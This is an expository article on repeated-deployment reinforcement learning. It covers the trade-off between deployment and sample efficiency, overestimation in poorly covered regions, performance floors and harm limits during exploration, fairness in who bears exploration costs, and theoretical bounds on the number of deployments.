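# Sample efficiency and safety when a deployed learning system collects data in poorly covered regions

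## Repeated deployment and the trade-off it creates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, records what follows, and changes how it will act next time. In a simulator it can do this millions of times at little cost. Outside a simulator, every trial affects a patient, a customer or a machine, and the people responsible usually want to inspect a new version before it is deployed. Many therefore work in rounds. They deploy one version, leave it unchanged while it gathers data, retrain it on that data, and deploy the next version.

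*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four deployments of HeartSteps, a phone and wearable system that prompts people to walk more. The first was with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, and the later ones were with adults who had stage 1 hypertension or obesity. Between deployments, the research team dropped suggestions that did not work, added sensors and revised the outcome they were trying to improve.

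### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each decision time, HeartSteps observes a *state*, which may include the time of day, the location, the weather and the person's recent activity. It then takes an *action*, which is either to send a walking suggestion or to send nothing. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as the step count over the next 30 minutes. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each state, and it may give each action a probability. In the first deployment, the policy was to send a suggestion with 60% probability and nothing with 40%.

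In the simplest case, called a *contextual bandit*, an action affects only the immediate reward. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is then the average reward for taking a in s, and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

In a *Markov decision process* the action also affects which state comes next, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A suggestion sent now may tire the user and make tomorrow's suggestion less welcome. The value of an action has to include those later effects:

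Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q appears on both sides, so an estimate of one action's value depends on an estimate of another's.

The many-step description is often more accurate, but it needs more data. For the second and third deployments of HeartSteps, the designers chose a bandit for each person because a few noisy observations per participant were not enough to fit a longer-range model. They added to the reward an estimate of later effects, computed from the first deployment's records. Gazi and colleagues say this made learning steadier but probably introduced bias, since the two populations differed.

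### The loop, step by step

*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) presents the procedure as a short algorithm. The version below adds a checking step.

1. Deploy a policy and keep it fixed.
2. Record a batch of data: each state, action, reward and next state, and the probability with which the policy chose the action.
3. Retrain on all the batches so far, including whatever data existed before the first deployment.
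4. Check the new policy before it goes live.
5. Deploy it, and return to step 2.

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* that safe reinforcement learning methods that use neural networks often give no safety guarantee in practice, so someone has to validate each policy before it is deployed.

Dong's team tested a small version of the loop on a real robot arm. They gave it five human demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a hook, then ran three rounds of 30 attempts each, retraining after every round. The success rate rose by 30% with a method that learned from both successes and failures. Retraining only on the successful attempts produced no improvement. The experiment covered one task with few trials, and the starting policy already succeeded some of the time. The researchers leave open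 how to begin from a policy that never succeeds.

### Between one fixed dataset and constant updating

Reinforcement learning ranges from *offline* methods, in which a system learns once from a fixed dataset, to *online* methods, in which the policy changes after every interaction or every few. Soft actor-critic, a widely used online algorithm, changes its policy so often that Matsushima's team counted half a million to a million deployments on standard simulated tasks. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a similar process on physical machines, with a fleet of robots that stream their experience to a central trainer and keep receiving its latest policy. If each policy change counts as a new deployment, the fleet starts one at every update.

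Repeated deployment falls between offline and online learning, and the literature has no settled name for it. "Growing batch", "semi-batch", "batch online" and "deployment-constrained" learning all mean roughly this. The meaning of "deployment" also varies. Gazi and colleagues use it for a whole period in which an algorithm is in service, even if the algorithm updates its policy during that period.

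The reasons for holding a policy fixed differ by field. *MUSBO* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2021) mentions trading firms, which test strategies against historical data because a strategy that keeps learning from noisy prices soon fits the noise. It also mentions recommendation services, which copy one policy to many servers and replace it on a schedule. In clinical trials, changing the algorithm partway through can invalidate the result.

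The reason to continue after one round is that a policy that differs from the old one reaches situations the old one did not. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives worst-case bounds that show how much fresh data can help. They apply to a policy that has learned from correct examples and errs in a fraction ε of situations like those in its data. Over a task of H steps, its expected mistakes can grow as H²ε, because one mistake may lead somewhere unfamiliar, where the error rate ε no longer holds and more mistakes follow. If the operator can instead run the learned policy and collect correct answers for the situations it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from 25 mistakes to 0.5.

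Suppose the loop makes I deployments and records B interactions in each, for a total of I × B interactions. A method has high *deployment efficiency* if it reaches a given performance with a small I, meaning few distinct data-collecting policies. It has high *sample efficiency* if it reaches that performance with a small I × B, however many policies collected the data. Ten deployments of 10,000 interactions yield as much data as 100,000 deployments of one interaction. With one check per deployment, the first plan requires ten checks and the second requires 100,000, so in practice humans would not check the second plan's policies at all.

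A method can need few samples but many deployments. In Matsushima's experiments, soft actor-critic needed far fewer samples than the team's own batch method, but it changed its policy at every sample. The total number of samples, I × B, also depends on what counts as a sample. The robot's three rounds of 30 attempts give a total of 90 if each attempt counts as one sample, and a much larger total if each individual movement does.

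### Why rarely tried actions look better than they are

Retraining usually means fitting a statistical model that predicts the value of each action, then building a policy that picks the actions with the highest predictions. Such a policy also tends to pick the actions whose values the model overestimates most.

If ten wordings of a message each work on exactly half the people who receive them, and each is tried on 20 people, the best-looking one will show a success rate of about 67% on average, by luck. No single estimate is biased; the 17-point inflation comes entirely from choosing the winner. With 2,000 people per wording, it shrinks to under two points. So when an action with 20 trials competes against one with 2,000, chance can push the rarely tried action's estimate much further above its true rate and make it look like the better choice.

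*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces this bias to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Economists and statisticians call the bias the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits the latter name to Smith and Winkler (2006).

When an action has never been tried, the model estimates its value by extending a pattern from other actions. Any error in the estimate comes from this extrapolation rather than from luck, and it can be any size. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. In the many-step case the error spreads, because the value of a familiar action includes the value of whatever the policy would do next. If that next action is untried and its estimate is far too high, the estimate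 for the familiar action will be too high as well.

In their most telling experiment, two copies of the same learning algorithm trained on the same records from a simulated hopping robot. One copy chose the robot's actions, while the other never acted and performed worse in every trial. In another test, the learner trained on a million steps recorded from an expert, but it soon chose actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged. Levine and colleagues show performance that rises and then collapses as training continues, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse.

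The copy that acted did better because when it overrated an action, it tried that action, got a poor reward and lowered the estimate. Training on a fixed dataset never provides this correction. The deployment loop provides it once per round, so an overestimate that gets past the check can affect up to B interactions before retraining removes it. Underestimates are worse in one respect, because a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries an underrated one, so no later batch contains the evidence that would correct it.

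The same bias can defeat the check on a new policy if the check uses a model fitted to the old data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* evaluated policies this way. It also simulated assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, under conditions where no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation still reported gains of about 60%. Published estimates of the gains in the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

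The usual precautions, including learning the policy and evaluating it on separate data, did not remove the effect. Models of this kind are designed to pull their estimates toward zero where data are sparse. The resulting bias is small across the old policy's decisions but can be large across the new policy's, because the optimiser tends to choose decisions with favourable estimation errors. This does not prove that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams behind the refugee studies, one team produced new estimates without a predictive model and found gains.

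Such estimates reweight recorded outcomes where the old and new policies agree. They need the probabilities from step 2 of the loop, and they cannot score an action the old policy never took.

### Staying out or going in

The *logging policy* is the policy that produced a set of records. Its *support* is the set of situations and actions it reaches with more than zero probability. A *low-support region* is a set of situations and actions with few or no examples in the records.

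An operator can keep the next policy out of poorly covered regions. The data then still support the model's predictions, but the next batch looks much like the last one and leaves the same regions poorly covered. If the best available action lies in one of those regions, retraining on more of the same data will not find it. The operator can instead let the policy enter them. This is *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly for the information it will provide. It exposes people or equipment to results that nobody could predict well. The harm may also reduce the amount of data collected, as in HeartSteps, where too many prompts can lead participants to abandon the app.

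Gazi and colleagues write that when earlier data cover only some situations, learning that starts from those data may be overly cautious, and aggressive exploration may be unsafe. The HeartSteps designers took a middle course in the second and third deployments by having the algorithm choose at random, with probabilities kept away from 0 and 1, so that every option kept producing some evidence. This probably reduced the benefit to participants at the time and made the records more useful for designing the next version. Su and colleagues' method targets low-support regions during data collection and discounts its predictions about them during retraining.

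How much exploration a service can afford depends on numbers. Imagine one that handles 10,000 requests per deployment and has three possible answers. The requests are all alike, and each either succeeds or fails, so this is the one-step case with a single state. (The batch size B is 10,000; answer B is something else.) The last deployment left these records:

| Answer | Requests | Successes | Success rate |
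|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,800 | 5,880 | 60% |
| B | 200 | 128 | 64% |
| C | 0 | 0 | unknown |

We assume that A's 60% is its true success rate. The service also has a *performance floor* of 57%, or 5,700 successes per deployment. This is the lowest average performance allowed while the system learns.

A retraining step that simply chose the answer with the highest recorded success rate would give answer B to all 10,000 requests. But B had only eight more successes in its 200 trials than the 120 expected at A's rate, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by about seven in either direction. Any prediction about answer C comes from the model's assumptions. Its true rate might be 20% or 90%, and more records of A and B would not settle which. Giving every request answer A would produce about 6,000 successes, 300 more than the floor requires, but would add no information about B or C.

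## Setting the safety requirement before the first deployment

The service with answers A, B and C can give C to 500 of its 10,000 requests and A to the rest without falling below its floor. Even if C never works, A's 60% success rate on the other 9,500 requests yields the required 5,700 successes. The period over which the floor applies determines whether the service may give C more often. A floor on the success rate also doesn't limit rare but serious harm. The operator has to choose the period and decide how to limit such harm before the first deployment.

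In the formulas below, J₁, J₂ and so on are the true average performance of the policy in each successive deployment, meaning its average over unlimited use. J_b is the true average of the *baseline policy*, the trusted policy already in use, which here gives everyone answer A. The operator can only estimate these averages from records, so each requirement has a number δ, the largest acceptable probability that it fails. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

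### Floors on average performance

A cumulative floor compares total performance since learning began with what the baseline would have achieved over the same period:

P[ J₁ + … + J_k ≥ (1 − α) · k · J_b, for every k ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the fraction of the baseline's performance the operator is willing to lose. The service's 57% floor corresponds to α = 0.05, since 95% of 60% is 57%. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) applies the limit after every interaction rather than after every deployment. Its example is a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of a company's traffic and will shut it down if the losses pass a threshold.

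Under a cumulative floor, good deployments build up a *safety margin* that later exploration can use. Suppose the service uses only A for two deployments, then gives C to 3,000 requests in the third. C's true success rate turns out to be 40%.

| Deployment | Requests given C | Expected successes | Success rate | Total so far | Cumulative floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 5,700 |
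| 2 | 0 | 6,000 | 60% | 12,000 | 11,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 5,400 | 54% | 17,400 | 17,100 |

The third deployment falls 300 successes short of 5,700, but the total is still 300 above the cumulative floor of 17,100. An operator who did not know C's success rate could safely try it on only 1,500 requests, because the total would then still reach 17,100 even if C never worked. A company that cares about its annual total might accept a bad third deployment. Such a result is harder to justify to patients in the third deployment if different patients did well in the first two.

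A floor on every deployment rules this out:

P[ J_k ≥ F, for every k ] ≥ 1 − δ

With F at 57%, the service can't save up a margin, and it is back to 500 trials of C per deployment. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) set such a floor for each *episode*, which is one complete run of a task, such as a robot's walk from one point to another. They prove that in environments with finitely many states and actions, their method's total loss over many episodes grows at nearly the same rate as it would without the floor.

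Li and colleagues also suggest that a floor on each episode can keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns to walk, but the formula only limits the average over all the ways an episode might go. A robot that walks well 99 times and falls down the stairs once can still have a high average.

### Comparing each version with the last

An operator can also compare each new policy with the one it replaces:

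P[ J_{k+1} ≥ J_k − ε, for every k ] ≥ 1 − δ

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes this requirement for services that people expect to improve with each update. It allows a small loss ε to leave room for exploration. The inequality has no confidence level, so an operator who estimates both averages from data needs to add one.

The allowed losses can accumulate. If ε is one percentage point and the service starts at 60%, ten successive versions can each pass the test and leave it at 50%. After an improvement, this requirement is stricter than a fixed floor, because once a version reaches 70%, the next one has to reach 69%.

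Testing each version against both its predecessor and the original prevents the gradual decline. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends both comparisons in the December 2024 version of its guidance on medical devices whose AI models change after release.

### Limits on particular states and outcomes

Suppose C succeeds 70% of the time but seriously harms one user in 1,000. Giving it to everyone would satisfy all the requirements above and harm about ten people per deployment. To prevent that, the operator needs a limit on the harm itself:

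P[ no forbidden state or outcome occurs ] ≥ 1 − δ

The operator also has to choose the period the requirement covers, which could be one use, one deployment or the whole learning process. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the strictest case, in which δ is zero and the limit holds even during training. The limit may apply to the total of a measured quantity over a run, to its value at each step, or to entry into a set of unsafe states. For example, a limit on a machine's total wear permits brief overheating, but a limit on its temperature at every step does not.

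Many methods described as safe enforce a weaker requirement than that word suggests. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a limit on *expected* cumulative cost as one of the most popular formulations. This formulation gives each action in each state a safety cost between 0 and 1 and keeps the average total below a threshold. Because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, much of the existing theory also applies to it.

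*SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) objects that a limit on expected cost only makes a system safe on average. If 990 of 1,000 runs have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100, the average is 1, so the policy meets a limit of 2. The paper instead uses *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of only the worst runs. The worst 5% are 50 runs with an average cost of 20, so the same policy exceeds the limit.

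With suitable costs, a limit on an average can still imply a limit on the probability of harm. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run has T + 1 steps. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe step earns a credit of δ/(T + 1). If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of having any unsafe step is at most δ too. (If later costs count for less, the probability can slightly exceed δ unless the operator tightens the limit.)

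The cost rule simplifies the calculation, but it excludes some policies that meet the limit on the probability of harm. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe region in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps satisfies a 5% limit, but it averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run, which is above the cost rule's limit of 0.05.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of the learning process, that every policy chosen has an acceptable *average* cost. Individual runs can still exceed the limit. "Safe with 95% confidence" may therefore mean a 95% chance that the average is acceptable or a 95% chance that nobody gets hurt, and the second is usually much harder to achieve.

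### How many harmless trials rule out a rare harm

If answer C harms one user in 1,000, the chance that 500 uses cause no harm is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The first deployment would therefore probably cause no harm, even though C would harm ten people per deployment once everyone received it.

To see what 500 harmless uses do rule out, find the harm rate p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

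(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.6%

The operator can say with 95% confidence that C's harm rate is below about 0.6%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons for calculating this limit. If n patients have had no complications and n is above 30, the upper limit on the complication rate is 3/n. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 1/0.05.

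That limit is far too high for many applications. If the service plans 500 uses of C in a deployment and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them causes serious harm, C's harm rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless trials, or 60 deployments of 500. At 99.9% confidence it takes about 69,000. If one trial causes harm, 95% confidence takes about 47,000 trials in total.

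An answer that only just meets the limit, with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 uses without harm. On average, three people would be hurt over that many uses. An answer ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

The count is also valid only if every use carries the same risk, independently of the others, and harm shows up promptly. If an injury takes months to appear, or if later users are frailer than earlier ones, 30,000 uses with no recorded harm support a weaker conclusion.

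The larger difficulty is that the operator would run all 60 deployments before showing that C was safe enough to deploy. Evidence that C meets a hard limit has to come first from another source, such as a simulator, knowledge of the physics, or trials in which harm is reversible. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues distinguish a policy that is safe once learned from a learning process that is safe throughout. Keeping the whole process safe generally requires assumptions about how the system behaves and where learning starts, such as a safe initial policy. Their method avoids those assumptions and accepts some violations during learning.

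### Choosing the baseline, the floor and δ

Kazerouni's team defines its floor as a fraction of the baseline's performance, while Li's team uses a fixed number. If requests become harder and A's success rate drops to 55%, a floor at 95% of the baseline drops to about 52%, but even the baseline can no longer meet a fixed floor of 57%.

A safety floor set relative to a baseline also allows as much harm as the baseline causes. If the current treatment harms one patient in 500, a rule that a new treatment must be no worse permits the same rate. Li and colleagues describe a baseline as possibly suboptimal but satisfactory to some degree, and someone has to check that it is satisfactory before learning starts.

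The operator also needs to know how well the baseline performs. Kazerouni and colleagues first assume that the operator knows its average reward, since companies usually have long records of their current strategy, and then extend their method to the case where the operator does not. For the example service, the 9,800 records of A would estimate its success rate to within about one percentage point. If the true rate were 59%, the service would have 200 spare successes per deployment instead of 300.

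A tighter floor slows learning. If the service lowers α from 5% to 2.5%, it can try C on only 250 requests per deployment instead of 500. In Kazerouni's worst-case analysis, the number of times the algorithm must use the baseline grows roughly in proportion to 1/α when the baseline may already be the best policy. For Li's method, the bound on the extra loss grows with 1/κ², where κ is the gap between the baseline and the floor, so halving the gap quadruples the bound. Both results are upper bounds, and the actual number of fallbacks and the actual extra loss may be much lower.

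The formulas above require every deployment to comply, so δ is the allowed probability that at least one of them doesn't. Suppose an operator tests 20 policies that are all slightly below the floor, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its policy. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64%. Limiting each test's error rate to 0.25% keeps that chance at or below 5%. The operator might accept a larger δ if a failure means a slightly worse message than if it means an injury.

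Who makes these choices depends on the field. In Kazerouni's example it is a company's manager. For medical devices in the United States, the manufacturer proposes its criteria and the regulator reviews them. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

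The December 2024 version gives more detail on testing, recommending that manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance and keep test data separate from training data. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change. For devices that update themselves automatically, the FDA suggests explicit boundaries on the range of updates. The guidance is not binding, but departing from a plan the FDA has authorised can have legal consequences.

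This approach suits a loop that holds each policy fixed and checks the next one before release. Experience with devices that keep adapting in use was more limited. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, an FDA official told an advisory committee, apparently in November 2024, that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

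A policy can meet a floor on average performance even when one group of users bears the entire loss. Suppose 9,000 of the service's requests come from experienced users and 1,000 from new users, and A works for 60% of each group. A new policy keeps the rate at 60% for experienced users but cuts it to 30% for new users. The total is 5,400 + 300 = 5,700, exactly at the floor. If the policy raised the experienced users' rate to 64%, it would meet the floor even if it failed every new user.

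A separate 57% floor for each group prevents this. With these floors, if C might fail every time, the service could try it on 450 experienced users and 50 new ones. Compliance is harder to check in the smaller group, because a success rate commonly varies by chance by about 1.5 percentage points over 1,000 requests, compared with half a point over 10,000.

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek, 2021) proves that policies that minimise the total loss from exploration divide that loss least fairly between groups, because they assign exploration to the most disadvantaged group whenever possible. Suppose the best known treatment works for 80% of one group and 50% of another, and an experimental treatment works for 40% of both. Each trial of the experimental treatment lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points in the first group and by only ten in the second, so the total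 loss is smallest if the second group undergoes all the trials.

Baek's alternative uses the Nash bargaining solution from economics, which picks the division with the largest product of the groups' gains. The resulting policies are fairer, but their total performance is slightly lower. Baek illustrates them with a case study of dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, across racial and age groups.

Avoiding exploration altogether can also harm people. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that giving every participant only the treatment that currently looks best can slow learning, and that the resulting lack of information can be unfair in other ways. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) describes exploration as a burden placed on current users for the benefit of future ones. It also shows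 that if users are varied enough, a system that always picks the action that currently looks best may learn what it needs without deliberate exploration. This result applies to a model in which rewards depend linearly on the features of users and actions, so an operator would need to check that the service resembles that model.

Even if the division is fair, the people involved may not have agreed to it. In the December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends labelling that explains that a device uses machine learning and that updates may change its performance. This labelling informs users, but it does not involve asking them to agree to receive an action chosen partly so that the system can learn from it.

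For the example service, meaningful consent would involve telling each user that they have a 5% chance of receiving C, and what C might do. Before the first trial, nobody knows C's harm rate. After 500 harmless trials, the operator could conclude from those records only that the rate is probably below 0.6%, and some users might reasonably refuse that risk. If those who refuse tend to be older or sicker than those who agree, the records of C will not cover people like them, and the operator will have little basis for giving them C later.

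## Planning how many deployments to make

Someone has to test, approve and install every new policy, and be ready to withdraw it, however much data it will collect. Huang and colleagues note that a new strategy in teaching software or medical treatment has to pass internal tests before anyone receives it, and that installing a policy on a robot can require manual work on the hardware. Zhang and Zanette (2023), in *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data*, add that a recommendation service may collect its data in minutes but need weeks to update its policy. Each new policy is also another chance for a bad one to pass the tests, so an operator who plans more deployments needs stricter tests.

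If F is the fixed cost of a deployment and c is the average cost of an interaction, including any harm from exploring, then I deployments of B interactions cost

I × (F + c × B)

A single deployment collects a given amount of data, I × B, with the least overhead, but the operator has to decide what to record before seeing any results.

Suppose the operator of the service with answers A, B and C expects 20,000 more requests and wants to try C as often as the service's 57% floor allows. In one deployment of 20,000 requests, the service can give C to 1,000, because C might never work. With two deployments of 10,000, it can give C to 500 requests in the first. If 200 of those succeed, the operator can be about 95% confident that C's true success rate is above 36%. Each further use of C then lowers the expected success rate on that request by at most 24 percentage points instead of 60, so the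 service can use C 1,250 times in the second deployment. The two-deployment plan tries C 1,750 times over the same number of requests, but it requires one more round of checks.

### Learning more from each batch

A method that makes few deployments has to improve the policy a great deal between them, using only recorded data. Matsushima and colleagues designed BREMEN (Behavior-Regularized Model-Ensemble) to do this by doing most of the trial and error in a learned model of the world.

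1. Deploy the current policy and record B steps. The first policy acts at random.
2. Train several neural networks on all the records so far. Each one predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they form an *ensemble of dynamics models*.
3. Train another network to imitate the policy that was just in use, from the latest batch only. The new policy starts as this imitation, with some random variation in its actions.
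4. Let the new policy act in imagined runs. At every step, pick one of the dynamics models at random and use its prediction as the next state.
5. Adjust the policy slightly so that it earns more reward in the imagined runs. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a set number of times, then deploy the result.

Each part limits the damage from the model's errors in regions with little data. A policy that exploits an error in one dynamics model gains less when the next prediction comes from another model. The new policy starts as an imitation of the last one, so it begins close to the existing data. The adjustments in step 5 are *trust-region* updates, which cap how much each update can change the policy's choice of actions, so a limited number of them can't move the policy far from where it started.

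The reasoning rests on a bound from earlier work. Here the *return* is the total discounted reward of a run, r_max is the largest reward in one step, ε_m is the model's prediction error on familiar situations, and ε_π is the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data:

true return ≥ imagined return − [ 2γ · r_max · (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · ε_π / (1 − γ) ]

The bound shows why both errors need to stay small, but it rarely guarantees anything in practice. With γ at 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100 × r_max, but a prediction error of only 1% makes the bracket 198 × r_max.

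The evidence for BREMEN is experimental. Matsushima's team tested it on four simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". Starting from a random policy, BREMEN learned successful policies in 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. Other methods on the same schedule, including soft actor-critic, often made little or no progress. When soft actor-critic updated after every step, as it usually does, it needed fewer steps in total but between 100,000 and 500,000 deployments.

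If BREMEN makes ten deployments of 100,000 steps and soft actor-critic makes 100,000 deployments of one step, the low end of its range, BREMEN uses 900,000 more steps but 99,990 fewer deployments. Under the cost formula, BREMEN then has the lower total cost whenever a deployment's fixed cost is more than about nine times the cost of a step. Almost any human check would cost more than that. However, the formula treats all steps as equally costly, and a bad policy stays in use far longer under BREMEN's schedule.

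Another experiment measured how much BREMEN can learn from a small batch without any new deployment. Trained on 50,000 half-cheetah steps recorded from a policy that scored about 4,100, BREMEN scored about 5,800, plain imitation 4,200, and the offline method from Fujimoto's team 1,300. On the ant, BREMEN scored 1,347 and imitation 1,270, a difference well within the variation between runs.

These results come from simulators, where a random first policy harms nobody. The experiments had no performance floor, and BREMEN's final policies were sometimes worse than those of unrestricted soft actor-critic. The method also assumes that the operator can calculate the reward for any imagined state. In HeartSteps, that would require predicting how many steps a person would take after a hypothetical message. Unlike Su and colleagues' method, BREMEN does not target poorly covered regions.

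### The smallest number of deployments that can work

Five to ten deployments were enough for these robots, but no method can keep the number that low for every task. Huang and colleagues prove this using *deployment complexity*, the number of deployments an algorithm needs to find, with probability 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one. They count data in whole runs, so B in their results is the number of runs per deployment. The operator must fix B in advance, and it may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

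Without that limit on B, one deployment would always be enough, because the system could act at random until it had tried every sequence of actions. With 10 actions and 20 steps there are 10²⁰ sequences, which is too many to try in practice.

The proofs concern *linear Markov decision processes*. In these, d numbers describe each combination of state and action, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those numbers. A run lasts H steps. In the worst case, the number of deployments has to be at least of order

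- d × H, if each deployment uses a *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same state;
- H / log_d(B × H), if the policy may also choose at random.

The hard case in the proof resembles a maze. Each room on the main route has d doors. One leads to the next room on the route, and the others lead to side rooms. The system has to find the one side room that offers a slightly better reward than the rest, and it can't tell which door is right until it has tried it.

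With ten doors per room, a policy that chooses at random reaches a particular room four steps ahead in about one run in 10,000. A batch of 10,000 runs therefore extends the known part of the maze by about four steps. The next policy can go straight to the edge of the known part and explore from there, so a maze of 20 steps takes about five deployments. Collecting 100 times as much data, or a million runs per deployment, extends the known part by about six steps each time and only reduces the number of deployments to four.

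A deterministic policy explores far less, since it opens the same doors in every run. For a maze of this size, an algorithm restricted to such policies provably needs more than 85 deployments to have a 90% chance of identifying the best one. An operator can avoid most of these deployments by using a mixture, which assigns each user one of many deterministic policies at random, as in a randomised experiment on a population.

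Real tasks can have the same layered structure. Huang's team gives the example of a treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients may stop coming, and the records will contain too few cases to show what works in the second stage. Learning about the second stage then requires better results in the first.

The bounds describe worst cases, and some tasks are much easier. Fewer deployments can be enough if runs start in many different situations, or if every situation is reachable within a few steps. In the service with answers A, B and C, every request is a complete run of one step, so the maze argument gives a minimum of only one deployment. The service needs a second one because of the performance floor.

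### What few deployments cost in data

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only H deployments. It explores one step of the run at a time. The first deployment covers the first step, the second uses those records to reach and cover the second step, and so on. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of runs that suffices for each deployment is

B ≈ d³H⁴ / (ε²ν²) + d⁷H² / ν¹⁴

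The *reachability coefficient* ν measures how hard it is to reach the least accessible kind of situation, even with a policy designed to get there. It lies between 0 and 1. Halving it multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

For example, suppose one of the d numbers is nonzero only in situations that no policy can reach in more than 1% of runs. Then ν is at most 0.1, and 1/ν¹⁴ is at least 100 trillion. No service could collect that much data. However, the formula gives a sufficient amount, which may be more than necessary. Huang's team conjectured that some dependence on reachability is unavoidable and left the question to future work.

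*Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) greatly reduced the extra data needed when deployments are limited. Its algorithm also makes H deployments, and if the operator asks for high enough accuracy, the total number of runs is of order d²H⁵/ε². This matches the best known result for algorithms that may change their policy after every run. So in this setting, limiting deployments need not increase the amount of data by much.

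Situations that are hard to reach still increase the amount of data needed in Qiao and Wang's result. Their algorithm needs an initial amount of data of order d⁹H³/λ⁴ before the better rate applies, where λ measures how well a single policy can cover all the directions in the data at once. Halving λ multiplies this amount by 16. Qiao and Wang also acknowledge that the calculation for choosing each exploration policy is impractical in general, so their algorithm is mainly a demonstration of what is possible.

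Both algorithms collect data without knowing the reward. This suits a project like HeartSteps, whose team revised its target outcome between deployments, because records that cover every part of the task stay useful when the goal changes. However, the system also explores parts of the task that turn out not to matter.

### Exchanging deployments for larger batches

An operator can choose how many deployments to make, from the minimum up to a new policy after every run. In Huang's algorithm for deterministic policies, making more deployments reduces the number of runs that suffices for each one. With about 2dH deployments, this number grows as H⁹d⁶/ε⁴, and with about 6dH, it grows as H⁵d^3.6/ε^2.4.

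If the target is a policy within 0.1 of the best (ε = 0.1), tripling the number of deployments cuts the ε part alone from 10,000 to about 250, so each deployment needs about a fortieth as many runs. Further increases bring smaller reductions, because the formula never falls below H⁴d³/ε², however many deployments there are.

These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and in 2022 Huang and colleagues left open whether the trade-off was exact. They also left open how many deployments a service needs when it has a limited number of users. If the plan requires 50,000 runs per deployment and only 10,000 users arrive each month, the operator can leave the policy in place for five months. That probably wastes time, since results from the first month could already have been used to improve the policy.

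*Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another algorithm for linear Markov decision processes that uses at most H exploration policies, close to the lower bound. The minimum number of deployments is therefore well understood in this setting, but it doesn't show how much data each additional deployment would save.

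*Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking* (2026) derives a tradeoff between deployments and samples for a different problem. An operator adjusts d quantities, such as the prices in a schedule, and learns from the results of each schedule it releases. Taking more samples of each schedule reduces the main term in the number of deployments from order d²/ε⁶ to order d²/ε², a factor of 10,000 when ε = 0.1, without increasing the total number of samples. Reducing the deployments by a further factor of d multiplies the total number of samples by d.

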